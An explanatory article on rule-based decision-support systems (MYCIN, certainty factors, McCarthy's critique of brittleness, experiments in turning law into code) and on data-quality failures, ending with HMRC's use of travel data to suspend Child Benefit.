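# Overreliance on rule-based decision-support systems and neglect of data quality

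## What rule-based decision support is

A rule-based decision-support system is software that applies if-then conditions to the recorded data of a case and returns advice about what to do. Doctors and pharmacists write the conditions for a program that warns of dangerous pairs of drugs, civil servants for one that calculates benefit awards, and investigators for one that flags claims as possible fraud. Artificial intelligence researchers began building such systems in the 1960s and 1970s, at first to capture what chemists and physicians know, and hospitals and public offices now use them routinely. Problems arise when users trust the output more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, which is called overreliance, and when nobody has asked whether the data are fit for how the rules use them.

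### Facts, rules and an inference procedure

Every rule-based system has a store of facts about the case, a rule base of if-then conditions, and an inference procedure that matches the rules against the facts and draws conclusions. Early programs mixed the rules with the procedure. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) recalled that his group at Stanford rewrote large parts of one such program as its knowledge of chemistry changed, and after a few rewrites began to keep the knowledge separate from the procedure.

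An invented case is small enough to work through by hand. A city pays a heating supplement to people on low incomes who live alone, and a woman of 70 applies. The tax office's file gives her monthly income as 900 euros, and the population register shows one adult at her address. The rule base holds three rules:

- Income rule: IF the recorded monthly income is below 1,000 euros, THEN the claimant has a low income.
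- Household rule: IF the register shows one adult at the address, THEN the claimant lives alone.
- Award rule: IF the claimant has a low income AND lives alone, THEN the claimant qualifies for the supplement.

In forward chaining, the procedure reasons from facts to a conclusion. It starts with the 900 euros, which satisfies the income rule, so it adds "low income" to the store of facts. The register entry satisfies the household rule, so it adds "lives alone". Both conditions of the award rule now hold, so the procedure concludes that she qualifies, and it stops because no rule can add a new fact.

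Backward chaining starts from the question of whether she qualifies. The procedure looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer it and finds the award rule. That rule needs two facts that are not yet in the store, so the procedure treats each as a new question. To decide whether her income is low, it uses the income rule, which requires a figure that the procedure looks up or requests from the user. For the household rule, it checks the register in the same way. If the file had shown an income of 1,400 euros, the procedure could have stopped without checking the register.

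*Major Lessons from This Work*, the concluding chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a book on the Stanford experiments edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), treats working forward and working backward as logically equivalent, so both lead to the same answer. It says the main virtues of working backward are that it is simple and requests only data relevant to the question.

### MYCIN and its certainty factors

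The program behind those experiments was MYCIN, which advised doctors on the diagnosis and treatment of blood infections and meningitis. *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (Shortliffe, 1976), the book version of Shortliffe's Stanford dissertation, describes the program. MYCIN was an expert system, a rule-based system whose rules are meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. It grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978.

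MYCIN stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, such as a culture, its site and the throat. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of its rules, RULE036, in both code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, at a strength of .6, that it is bacteroides. RULE060, an example in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, uses that conclusion to produce a list of five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top.

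The program worked backward from the goal. To identify an organism, it gathered all the rules about identity and checked their conditions, prompting the doctor for any missing fact that no rule could supply. If the doctor did not know, the program skipped the rule. When too many facts were missing, it reported that it could not reach a reliable conclusion.

The .6 is a certainty factor. The scale runs from −1, for a statement that is certainly false, to 1, for one that is certainly true. The arithmetic is simple. A rule's conditions together receive the lowest factor that any one of them has, and the program multiplies this by the factor of the rule. Suppose that the stain and the shape are beyond doubt but growth without oxygen has a factor of only .8. The conclusion "bacteroides" then gets .8 × .6 = .48. If a separate rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of .3, the program combines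 the two positive values $x$ and $y$ as

$$x + y(1 - x) = .48 + .3 \times .52 \approx .64.$$

Many of MYCIN's tests treated a value of .2 or less as if nothing were known.

The chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that a factor of .64 expresses in part how far the evidence raises belief in a conclusion, which is not the same as a 64 per cent probability that the conclusion is true. The increase in belief and the resulting probability are nearly equal when the conclusion was very unlikely beforehand, as any one organism is among many candidates, so the two were easy to confuse. They differ more for yes-or-no questions. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a critical analysis by J. Barclay Adams, describes the factors as physicians' estimates of how strongly a finding tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis, but the experts often took the stakes into account as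 well. The rule on burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of .2 could mean either a weak link that the expert was sure of or a link that the expert half doubted.

The formula also doesn't check whether several rules rest on the same underlying evidence. Ten rules of .1 each, all pointing to one organism, raise its certainty factor to about .65. The Stanford group knew of this and reported that it never became a serious problem for infections. In 1979 Clancey and Cooper, two members of the project, tested how much the exact numbers mattered by running ten meningitis cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. When the factors could only be 0, .2, .4, .6, .8 or 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they could only be 0, .5 or 1, the list changed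 in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatments probably changed less often because one drug often covers several organisms, so the result may not carry over to fields where each conclusion calls for its own response.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to learn why it asked a question and HOW to learn how it reached a conclusion. Buchanan put these commands at the centre of the design because the user often bears responsibility for acting on the advice. He also reported a blind test in which eight outside experts rated treatments for ten meningitis cases, with one point for each acceptable rating. MYCIN scored 52 out of 80, and the best of the Stanford faculty scored 50, a difference too small to be meaningful. The experts rejected MYCIN's advice in the other 28 ratings. The group never tried MYCIN on the hospital wards and retired its knowledge base in 1978. But according to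 the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, its certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

### Advice, automated decisions and learned models

MYCIN was decision support because it left the prescription to the doctor. In decision support, a person weighs the system's output and then decides, whereas an automated decision takes effect without that step. The three rules for the heating supplement would be decision support if a caseworker considered the result before signing the award, but they would automate the decision if the computer sent out the payment or refusal by itself. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) treats the difference as one of degree, from systems that only recommend a choice to systems that carry out their own recommendations. It adds that the law may increasingly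 require a human to make the final decision, citing Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Whether a person makes the final decision is separate from where the system's conditions came from. People write the conditions in a rule-based system, while a program derives them from examples in a learned model. Solans and colleagues used a learned model in their own experiment, an online game in which players drilled for oil on a map and software suggested where to drill. The software fitted a linear model to the results of 20 random test drills and recommended squares with a high predicted yield.

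A learned model picks up the faults in its training examples before it handles any real cases, while a written rule without such faults can still give a wrong result when someone applies it to a false record. Many working systems combine the two, for instance with a written rule that opens an investigation whenever a learned risk score passes a set threshold.

### What has to hold for the output to be right

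An output is sure to be right when three conditions hold together:

1. The rule is correct.
2. The rule applies to this case.
3. The data are true and mean what the author of the rule assumed.

A decision on the heating supplement can fail on each of these points. If the law sets the limit at 1,000 euros after tax and the programmer applied it to income before tax, the rule is wrong for everyone near the limit. If the claimant lives in a care home that pays for the heating, the rule may match a sensible law and still not fit her, because it was written with private households in mind. If her son moved in last month and has not yet registered, the record of her household is wrong.

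Data can also fail less noticeably, by being accurate but unsuitable for the rule. Suppose the tax office calculates its 900 euros by dividing a year's earnings by twelve, and the claimant earned nothing until July and 1,800 euros a month since. The average is correct, but the income rule requires the amount she has to live on now. This problem arises easily with external data, which another body collected for its own purpose, and both of the city's sources are external.

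The builders of expert systems knew that they could not take these conditions for granted. Buchanan listed missing or erroneous data, missing or erroneous rules and an inaccurate model as sources of uncertainty, and held that complete and correct data are never guaranteed in practice. He also said that the programs contained little knowledge of their own limits and gave little guidance on whether they suited a new problem. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how MYCIN asked doctors whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The rules that used the answer were sound only if the doctor and the expert who wrote them understood the word in the same way. Rule writers could add clarifications, but these could not remove all ambiguity.

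Certainty factors help only partly, because they carry forward only the doubts that someone has entered, such as an expert's doubt about a link or a doctor's about an answer. If everybody believes a false entry, the system treats it as certain. The HOW command has the same limit. In a consultation that Buchanan reproduced, the user asked how MYCIN had established that the patient was more than ten days old, and MYCIN replied that the user had given the age as 34 years. The explanation traced the reasoning correctly, but only back to what the user had entered, so it would have been just as orderly if the age had been mistyped.

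Even if each of the three conditions held in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about 86. Some of the remaining outputs would be right by luck, as when an outdated income figure happens to fall on the correct side of the limit, and the user would see no difference between these and sound outputs. Someone who treats the system as infallible takes the rule, its fit and the data for granted. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, makes that easy to do without noticing.

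### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual vocabulary for such failures comes from research on aircraft, control rooms and other automated workplaces. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring properly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that operators are left with whatever tasks have not been automated. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) applied the terms misuse and disuse to automated aids.

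False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who overlooked the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs. If one benefit claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a rule flags every fraud along with 5 per cent of honest claims, it will flag about 51 claims in 1,000, of which about 50 are honest. Staff who learn from experience that most flags are false may stop reading them and miss the fraudulent claim. Abuse can lead to either misuse or disuse.

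Misuse in this sense differs from systematic misuse, the routine use of a system for decisions that its rules or data cannot support. A doctor who accepts one bad recommendation from a well-suited program has relied on it too much, but the misuse need not be systematic. Conversely, if the city knows that a fifth of its register is out of date and still uses it to settle every heating claim, the misuse is systematic even when the caseworkers distrust the register and follow the result only because they are instructed to. Abuse is closer to systematic misuse, since designers and managers are responsible for both. But Parasuraman and Riley defined abuse by its disregard for how people perform alongside the machine, and a system can suit its operators well while its data are unfit for the decisions they use it to make.

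## What written rules leave out

People write rules with certain cases in mind, and the rules can fail on other cases in four ways. The writer may have overlooked an exception, the system may treat an unrecorded fact as false, someone may apply the rules to a problem they do not cover, or the world may change after the rules are written. The lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) touched on all four, with MYCIN as its main example. McCarthy, an artificial intelligence researcher, had called for programs with common sense since 1958.

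### Missing exceptions

Most general statements about the world have exceptions, and nobody can list all of them in advance. Researchers call this the qualification problem. McCarthy's example, in the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Reasoning*, is the statement that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches can't, nor can a bird that has lost certain feathers. More exceptions may turn up later, and so may exceptions to the exceptions. A programmer who tries to be thorough ends up with a rule of this form:

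IF bird AND NOT penguin AND NOT ostrich AND NOT missing feathers AND NOT …, THEN can fly.

The list of exceptions to a rule such as "birds fly" has no natural end. Each added exception also requires more data, because the system must find out whether a bird is a penguin before it can conclude that the bird flies. Checking every possible case is also impractical, since 20 yes-or-no circumstances combine in more than a million ways.

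People cope by drawing a conclusion and taking it back when they learn more. In McCarthy's example, someone who knows that a friend has a car may plan to ask for a ride, drop the plan after hearing that the car is being repaired, and revive it after hearing that the car will be ready in half an hour. Standard logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added.

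The rule "IF speed exceeds the limit, THEN issue a ticket" looks complete, but it needs an exception for a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that many offences allow a defence of necessity, and that the designers of an automated system have to settle all such questions beforehand. A police officer can listen to the driver's explanation at the roadside. The designers could add "AND NOT emergency" to the rule, but a speed sensor collects no data on whether there is an emergency. Hartzog and colleagues quote an early version of this objection from Plato's *Statesman*, which holds that people and their actions differ too much for any simple law to be best for everyone at all times.

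### Facts that nobody recorded

Programmers often get around the endless list of exceptions with the closed-world assumption, under which anything the records do not show to be true counts as false. A bird counts as an ordinary bird unless a record shows that it is a penguin. The rule can run without a check on every exception, but a missing record has the same effect as a recorded "no".

Whether it is safe to draw a conclusion from missing information depends on how the records came about. McCarthy imagined a customer who orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, who had no need to mention that the bird could fly. If the builder adds a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder. The builder may assume that the bird can fly unless told otherwise, because the customer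 knows the bird, can see that flight matters to a cage, and had every chance to speak up. Similarly, an airline lists all its flights in its timetable, so a traveller can safely conclude that an unlisted flight does not exist.

The city's household rule relies on a population register that can be wrong, because residents can fail to register. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claimants share their home with another adult, and that 80 per cent of those other adults have registered. The register then shows 760 claimants as living alone, but 60 of them, or about 8 per cent, do not. If everyone registered, this error would disappear without any change to the rule.

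British officials stopped child benefit for parents whose return journeys were missing from travel data, treating a missing record as evidence that the parent had not returned. A designer can avoid this inference, much as MYCIN's designers did, by giving each fact a third possible value, "unknown". More cases then have to wait for a person to review them, which is often what the operator bought the system to prevent.

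### Brittleness and the cholera case

McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. Such systems fail suddenly. A human specialist asked about an unfamiliar disease will usually hesitate or send the patient to a colleague, but a rule whose conditions happen to match produces its advice in the usual form.

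McCarthy's example was cholera, a disease outside MYCIN's field. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy said the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

The rule about the antibiotic was sound, but the program had no way to represent the course of the patient's illness. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and none stood for illness or death. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture, explains that MYCIN's rules went straight from the facts about a patient to a treatment, with no forecast of its effects, so MYCIN could not answer what might happen if the doctor gave penicillin. This did little harm in its own field, because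 the doctors who supplied the rules had already thought about the effects. In cholera, however, the antibiotic works on the bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid, and the loss of fluid is what kills. McCarthy considered finding a convenient way to express such concurrent events a major unsolved problem.

A programmer could patch this case with a rule that calls for fluids whenever the organism is cholera, but that rule wouldn't cover other diseases that kill through fluid loss. McCarthy doubted that if-then rules could adequately represent common-sense facts, since each rule ties a fact to one procedure. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to work out why a dog barked when an intruder stepped on the gravel. A rule base needs a separate rule for each use, so someone has to anticipate each one.

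McCarthy also acknowledged that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea in his example needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He suspected that some of the worry about MYCIN came from programmers' habit of thinking users are idiots. In the discussion afterwards, an audience member proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, physician and patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too, though many other kinds of program would be useless without it.

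The reply is a good one for MYCIN, but it depends on conditions that many later systems do not meet. There has to be a user, who knows something the rules leave out and is free to depart from the advice. A doctor at the bedside can hardly overlook the diarrhoea, but a caseworker who decides a heating claim from a file may know nothing about the claimant beyond the data the rules have already used. If the computer sends out the refusal by itself, only the person who receives it can apply common sense. The questioner remarked that a patient whose doctor and program both lacked common sense would have to get up and leave, but a benefit claimant usually has no other office to go to.

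The reply is also weaker when the conditions match for a reason nobody would suspect. Hartzog and colleagues describe a robotic car that slides through a stop sign in the snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. In another example, a repair crew forgets to take down an electronic construction-zone sign, and the car drives at 15 miles per hour on a freeway. Anyone inside the car would notice both errors, but someone reading the log later would find a proper stop and a lawful speed.

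### Words that depend on a purpose

Legal rules pose another difficulty because legislators write them in general words that other people have to interpret. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated this in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of cases that the word alone does not decide. To decide one of those cases, a judge has to consider what the rule is for.

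To code the rule, a programmer needs a list of what counts as a vehicle. The list can settle whether roller skates count, but whoever writes it is making the judge's decision before any case has come up, and perhaps without asking what the town wanted for its park.

Fuller objected that purpose matters in the core as well. Suppose local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. No dictionary will show whether the rule forbids it. His second example is a rule that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger who nodded off upright on a bench at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. A program with the condition "IF asleep in the station" would fine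 the passenger and release the other man. A more precise definition of sleep would not help, because the program would have classified both men correctly.

If Hart is right that most cases fall within a settled core, software could decide those and pass the rest to a person. On Fuller's view, software can't reliably tell these cases apart, because the memorial truck fits the definition of a vehicle as well as a delivery van does. Ordinary administration mostly supports Hart, since a great many claims raise no question about what a word means. But the problem of identifying the others remains, and those are the cases in which a claimant most needs a person's review.

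### Experiments in turning law into code

Programs written to enforce the same speed limit can issue very different numbers of tickets. Scholars who favour automation usually recommend it for laws with definite terms, such as income tax, and a speed limit should be even easier to automate. In 2013 Lisa Shay and colleagues, most of them at the US military academy at West Point, tested how programmers would do it in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, 52 programmers worked separately with the same sensor data, a record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Each wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

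The programmers disagreed because the law left open questions that nobody had needed to answer before. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and stops the car once, but a sensor records speed continuously, so the programmers had to choose whether a long stretch above the limit was one offence or one for each reading. Hartzog and colleagues report that under the strictest interpretation, a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where police stationed at most two cars on a given day. The programmers also had to decide how far over the limit a driver could go without getting a ticket. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it, and most officers overlook the first few miles per hour.

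Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year students with two weeks for the task. One group had to implement the letter of the law. Another also received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed, and a third received both the specification and a briefing on it. Professionals might have agreed with one another more often than students did, but even a skilled programmer cannot work out how many offences a minute of speeding contains if the legislature never said. Shay and colleagues concluded that a finished program applies its rules without bias, but that those rules already contain the programmer's own reading of the law.

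Putting a lawyer on the team is the usual remedy. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US bankruptcy statute and asked them to build a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The excerpt deals separately with debts from fraud, family support and student loans, so a correct tool has to consider each one. Although this part of the task had a definite answer, only two tools got it right, one from each type of team. Several teams thought the law forgave fraud debts if the debtor enrolled in school. One law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so the tool would never ask about the other two kinds.

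The excerpt also lets a debtor escape a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". None of the teams without a lawyer recognised that this phrase was ambiguous. Six of their tools left lay users to decide whether it applied to them, two borrowed a definition from an unrelated law, and one dropped the exception and treated every student loan as inescapable. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' standards but interpreted them strictly so that a program could apply them, which made their tools harsher than the law. The sixth referred the user to an attorney.

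The numbers are small, and the teams worked for a few hours rather than months, but their errors resemble those in real systems. Escher and colleagues cite a Colorado benefits system that asked food-assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that does not appear in the law. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) found that programmers had built erroneous rules into public-benefit systems, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose.

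Language models might now do this translation. Researchers at Georgetown University tested them on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in seven US states. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that models from 2024 scored an average of 2 out of 5 for completeness when asked who is eligible for a programme overall, and 3.1 when asked about one criterion at a time. In these trials the chatbots answered without the official manuals, and the two people who graded the answers were not experts in the policies. In later trials the researchers supplied the manuals and asked for rules or code. They concluded that a model can help to write the code, but policies with complex logic still require outside knowledge and human oversight.

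These scores do not indicate what current models can do. The state of the source documents is a more lasting obstacle. California's food assistance manual runs to 1,395 pages, and its Medicaid plan is partly scanned pages on which someone has crossed out revoked policy with a pen. Even a model that read all of this perfectly would leave out every exception that the people who wrote the policy forgot to include.

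### Rules that age

A rule that is correct when written can later become wrong without anyone changing it. McCarthy's example was Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. When a doctor entered new bacteria, the program returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew that something was missing. Some experts told McCarthy that it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on small computers if there was a way to keep its database up to date.

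XCON shows how much work it can take to keep rules up to date. The computer manufacturer DEC used this expert system to work out which parts, down to the cables, a customer's order needed. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began to rewrite the system in it. Some of the changes may have corrected old mistakes rather than accounted for new products. Even so, the rules would not have stayed reliable for long if DEC had stopped updating them.

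Most fields change more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue, and slower change is easier to miss. Suppose prices and the heating claimant's pension both rise by 3 per cent a year while the income limit stays at 1,000 euros. After four years her pension would have grown from 900 euros to 1,013, and she would lose the supplement although she could buy no more than before. Nobody would have made an error in the program or in her file. Public offices also struggle with changes they know about. One state official told the Georgetown researchers that updating code in older benefit systems was "a scramble".

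### What tests of the rules can show

Developers can test a rule base for consistency (no set of facts leads to contradictory conclusions) and completeness (every combination of the listed conditions leads to some conclusion). Both tests are useful, and software can do much of the testing. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) argues more broadly that tools from programming-language research are useful for legal problems. A developer may even be able to use such tools to prove that a program meets its specification.

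These methods can miss errors in both the rules and the data, as the heating supplement shows. Its two conditions give four combinations. The claimant qualifies in one and not in the other three, so the rules are complete and consistent. They would still be if a typing error had set the limit at 100 euros instead of 1,000, so testing for completeness and consistency can't confirm that the limit is correct. The test also can't reveal the forgotten care home, because the care home is not among the conditions, or the unregistered son, because it takes the register's entry as given. The proof can miss the exception too, because the specification may omit it.

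Testing the finished program on sample cases helps only if someone independently knows the right answers. Every team in the bankruptcy experiment tested its program, and none recognised the errors in it. The computer scientists ran most of the tests, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing. A team that mistakenly believes the law ignores student loans once there is a fraud debt will enter both debts, see no advice about the loan, and count the test as passed. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the program's answers with decisions people made without it, based on the facts of the case and the law itself.

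## When the data do not fit the rule

The heating claimant's average income was accurate but unsuitable for the rule, so data quality has to mean fitness for a particular use, not just accuracy. Nobody can judge that from a database alone, because the same data can be good enough for one rule and useless for another.

### Accuracy, completeness, timeliness and relevance

Suppose a hospital program warns doctors when a dose is too high for a child. It has one rule: IF the prescribed dose exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of recorded weight, THEN show a warning. The rule is correct for the drug and uses only the weight in the patient's file.

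Accuracy means that the record matches the fact. If a nurse types 41 kilograms instead of 14, the program will accept any dose up to 410 milligrams for a child who should have no more than 140. Completeness means that every case the rule has to cover has a record. When the weight is missing, the program can't calculate a limit. If its designer let it skip such cases without a message, the doctor sees the same empty screen as after a safe prescription. Timeliness means that the record is recent enough. A weight of 14 kilograms may have been right before a long illness, but the child may now weigh 11 and need a lower limit.

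A record is relevant if it measures what the rule requires. Suppose a child wearing a plaster cast weighs 16 kilograms, including two kilograms of plaster. The full weight is needed to choose a hoist, which must lift the cast too, but a drug dose should be based on the child's own weight of 14 kilograms. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault of this kind because it applied annual income figures to a benefit that depended on fortnightly income.

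Software can catch some of these faults. A range check would reject a weight of 410 kilograms but accept 41, and a comparison with the child's age would probably catch 41 too. A date on the entry shows how old the weight is. None of these checks would find the plaster cast, because 16 kilograms is a plausible weight and the scales worked. Someone has to know how the hospital got the weight to find that fault.

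This knowledge is often missing for external data. The organization that collected the records may maintain them well for its own purpose but have no reason to correct faults that matter only to other users. It may not know that another office uses them.

### Many fields, each nearly always right

Most rules use more than one field, and small error rates add up. If a rule needs ten fields, each is right in 98 per cent of cases, and the errors are independent of one another, all ten are right in

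$$.98^{10} \approx .82$$

or about 82 per cent of cases. In 1,000 cases, roughly 180 contain at least one error. For 98 per cent of cases to be free of errors, each field would have to be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

Errors are seldom independent in practice. A clerk who opens the wrong patient's file may get all ten fields wrong at once, and if errors always clustered like this, 98 per cent of cases would be entirely correct. If no two errors ever fell in the same case, the share would be 80 per cent. The share of entirely correct cases therefore lies between 80 and 98 per cent, whatever the pattern of errors. Not every error changes the result, since a weight that is wrong by 100 grams will rarely move a dose across the limit. But a buyer who is truthfully told that a database is 98 per cent accurate, field by field, still does not know how many decisions will rest on a false entry.

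### Matching records from two sources

Offices often use external data for matching, in which a program compares two sets of records and flags people whose entries seem to conflict. Suppose a benefit has a million claimants, of whom 1 per cent have moved abroad and lost their entitlement. A match with travel records catches 90 per cent of those who moved and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other claimants.

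- Of the 10,000 claimants abroad, the match flags 9,000.
- Of the 990,000 claimants at home, it flags 9,900.
- Of all 18,900 flags, 9,000 are right, which is 48 per cent.

The match wrongly flags only one resident in 100, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. As with the fraud flags, the cause is the low base rate. A more sensitive match that caught all 10,000 emigrants instead of 9,000 would raise the share of correct flags only from 48 to 50 per cent.

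A second check on the flagged cases helps far more. Suppose staff look for each flagged person in payroll records, and this clears four fifths of the residents and none of the emigrants. Then 1,980 wrong flags remain, so 9,000 of the 10,980 flags are right, or 82 per cent. The gain depends on the two sources having different faults. A cancelled flight doesn't affect payroll records, so staff can use them to correct the match, but not to clear a resident who has no employer.

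Some false matches are coincidences. Suppose two US states compare their voter rolls to find people who have registered in both, and treat the same name and date of birth as a match. Each roll has 500 men called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. There are 250,000 ways to pair a man from one state with a man from the other, and about 11 of those pairs will share a birth date by chance, even if every entry is correct. If one John Smith has registered twice, the officials get about 12 matches, of which 11 involve two different people. A name and birth date are enough to find a voter's card in one office, but not to identify a person across two large populations. An extra field, such as part of a social security number, would remove nearly all the coincidences, provided both states had recorded it for everyone.

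Matching for citizenship can also fail because a licence record is out of date. Suppose a woman correctly tells the driver's licence office at 25 that she is not a citizen, becomes one at 30 and then registers to vote. The office has no reason to ask her again until she renews her licence. A program that compares the voter roll with the licence file will flag her, although both records were true when they were made. This error is systematic because it recurs for naturalised citizens with old licences and does not affect people who were citizens from birth. An error rate averaged over all voters would therefore conceal how often the match is wrong about the people it is most likely to flag.

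### Travel records and Child Benefit

The UK's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran a data match much like the one with a million claimants. HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. After a first claim, it may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, puts overpayments in 2024–25 at an estimated £270 million, or 2 per cent of Child Benefit spending. Claims that continue after a family moves abroad are one of the most common causes.

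In 2021 HMRC began to discuss using travel data from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders. The data come mainly from details that airlines and other carriers must send before a journey, so they record who intended to travel, including passengers who cancelled or missed the flight. The UK collects no border control data when people leave, and the systems from which the Home Office shares data hold none on people arriving. The Home Office advised HMRC that the travel data could not by themselves establish where someone lives and were a starting point for further enquiries.

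In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned those who, according to airline data, had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. According to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, entitlement ends after eight weeks of living abroad, so the threshold left some margin. Of the 4,262 matches, HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death or a posting abroad as a crown servant. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, from the system employers use to deduct income tax, and removed another 527 claimants who evidently still had a job in the UK.

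HMRC immediately stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It eventually judged 2,245 of them, or 61 per cent, to be ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other checks on Child Benefit.

These results are close to the invented example. The ineligible claimants made up 1.1 per cent of the sample, and the match wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the others. The pilot has no figure to compare with the example's 90 per cent, because HMRC investigated only the people the match returned and could not tell how many emigrants it had missed. The payroll check was much weaker than the one in the example. It cleared 527 of the 1,938 eligible claimants among the investigated matches (27 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the example) and raised the share of correct flags only from 54 to 61 per cent.

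So even in the pilot, 1,411 eligible families lost their payments while they proved that they lived in the UK. HMRC took the 61 per cent as support for suspending payments immediately. The figure is good support for sending a letter, which takes up some of an eligible family's time, but the other 39 per cent matter more when deciding whether to stop payments before anyone has replied.

### What changed between the pilot and the rollout

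HMRC began the full exercise in August 2025 with a weaker process. At a workshop in May, staff had decided to move the PAYE check from the start of an enquiry to the end. According to the National Audit Office, the main reason was that the experienced officers HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In November HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that it had dropped the check to "streamline the process", the BBC reported. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise as a whole and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of the change.

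The period covered by the travel data also grew, from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had started. It told the auditors that nothing had looked unusual because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. That share was a poor check because it does not show when claimants were away, so it could stay constant while the meaning of a flag changed.

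Claimants who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, now received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC had not tested this form; the one used in the pilot had 14 questions.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate any of these decisions and that staff suspended each payment by hand. The match was therefore formally decision support, but without the payroll check staff had less to weigh against it. By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payments in all of them. It became aware of a problem around the middle of that month, when calls from claimants rose and newspapers and MPs took up their cases. HMRC opened the most enquiries, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October, and stopped opening them at the end of the month.

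### Whom the match wrongly flagged

Some families had never taken the flights they booked. The Detail, one of the two outlets that first exposed the problem, reports in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that one family's child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other parents had booked business trips and changed their plans without cancelling the flight. The records correctly showed that these flights had been booked.

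Others had returned by a route the data did not cover. The match used only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to have stayed away. HMRC in effect applied the closed-world assumption to journeys home. There were also mistakes, such as travel records attached to the wrong person.

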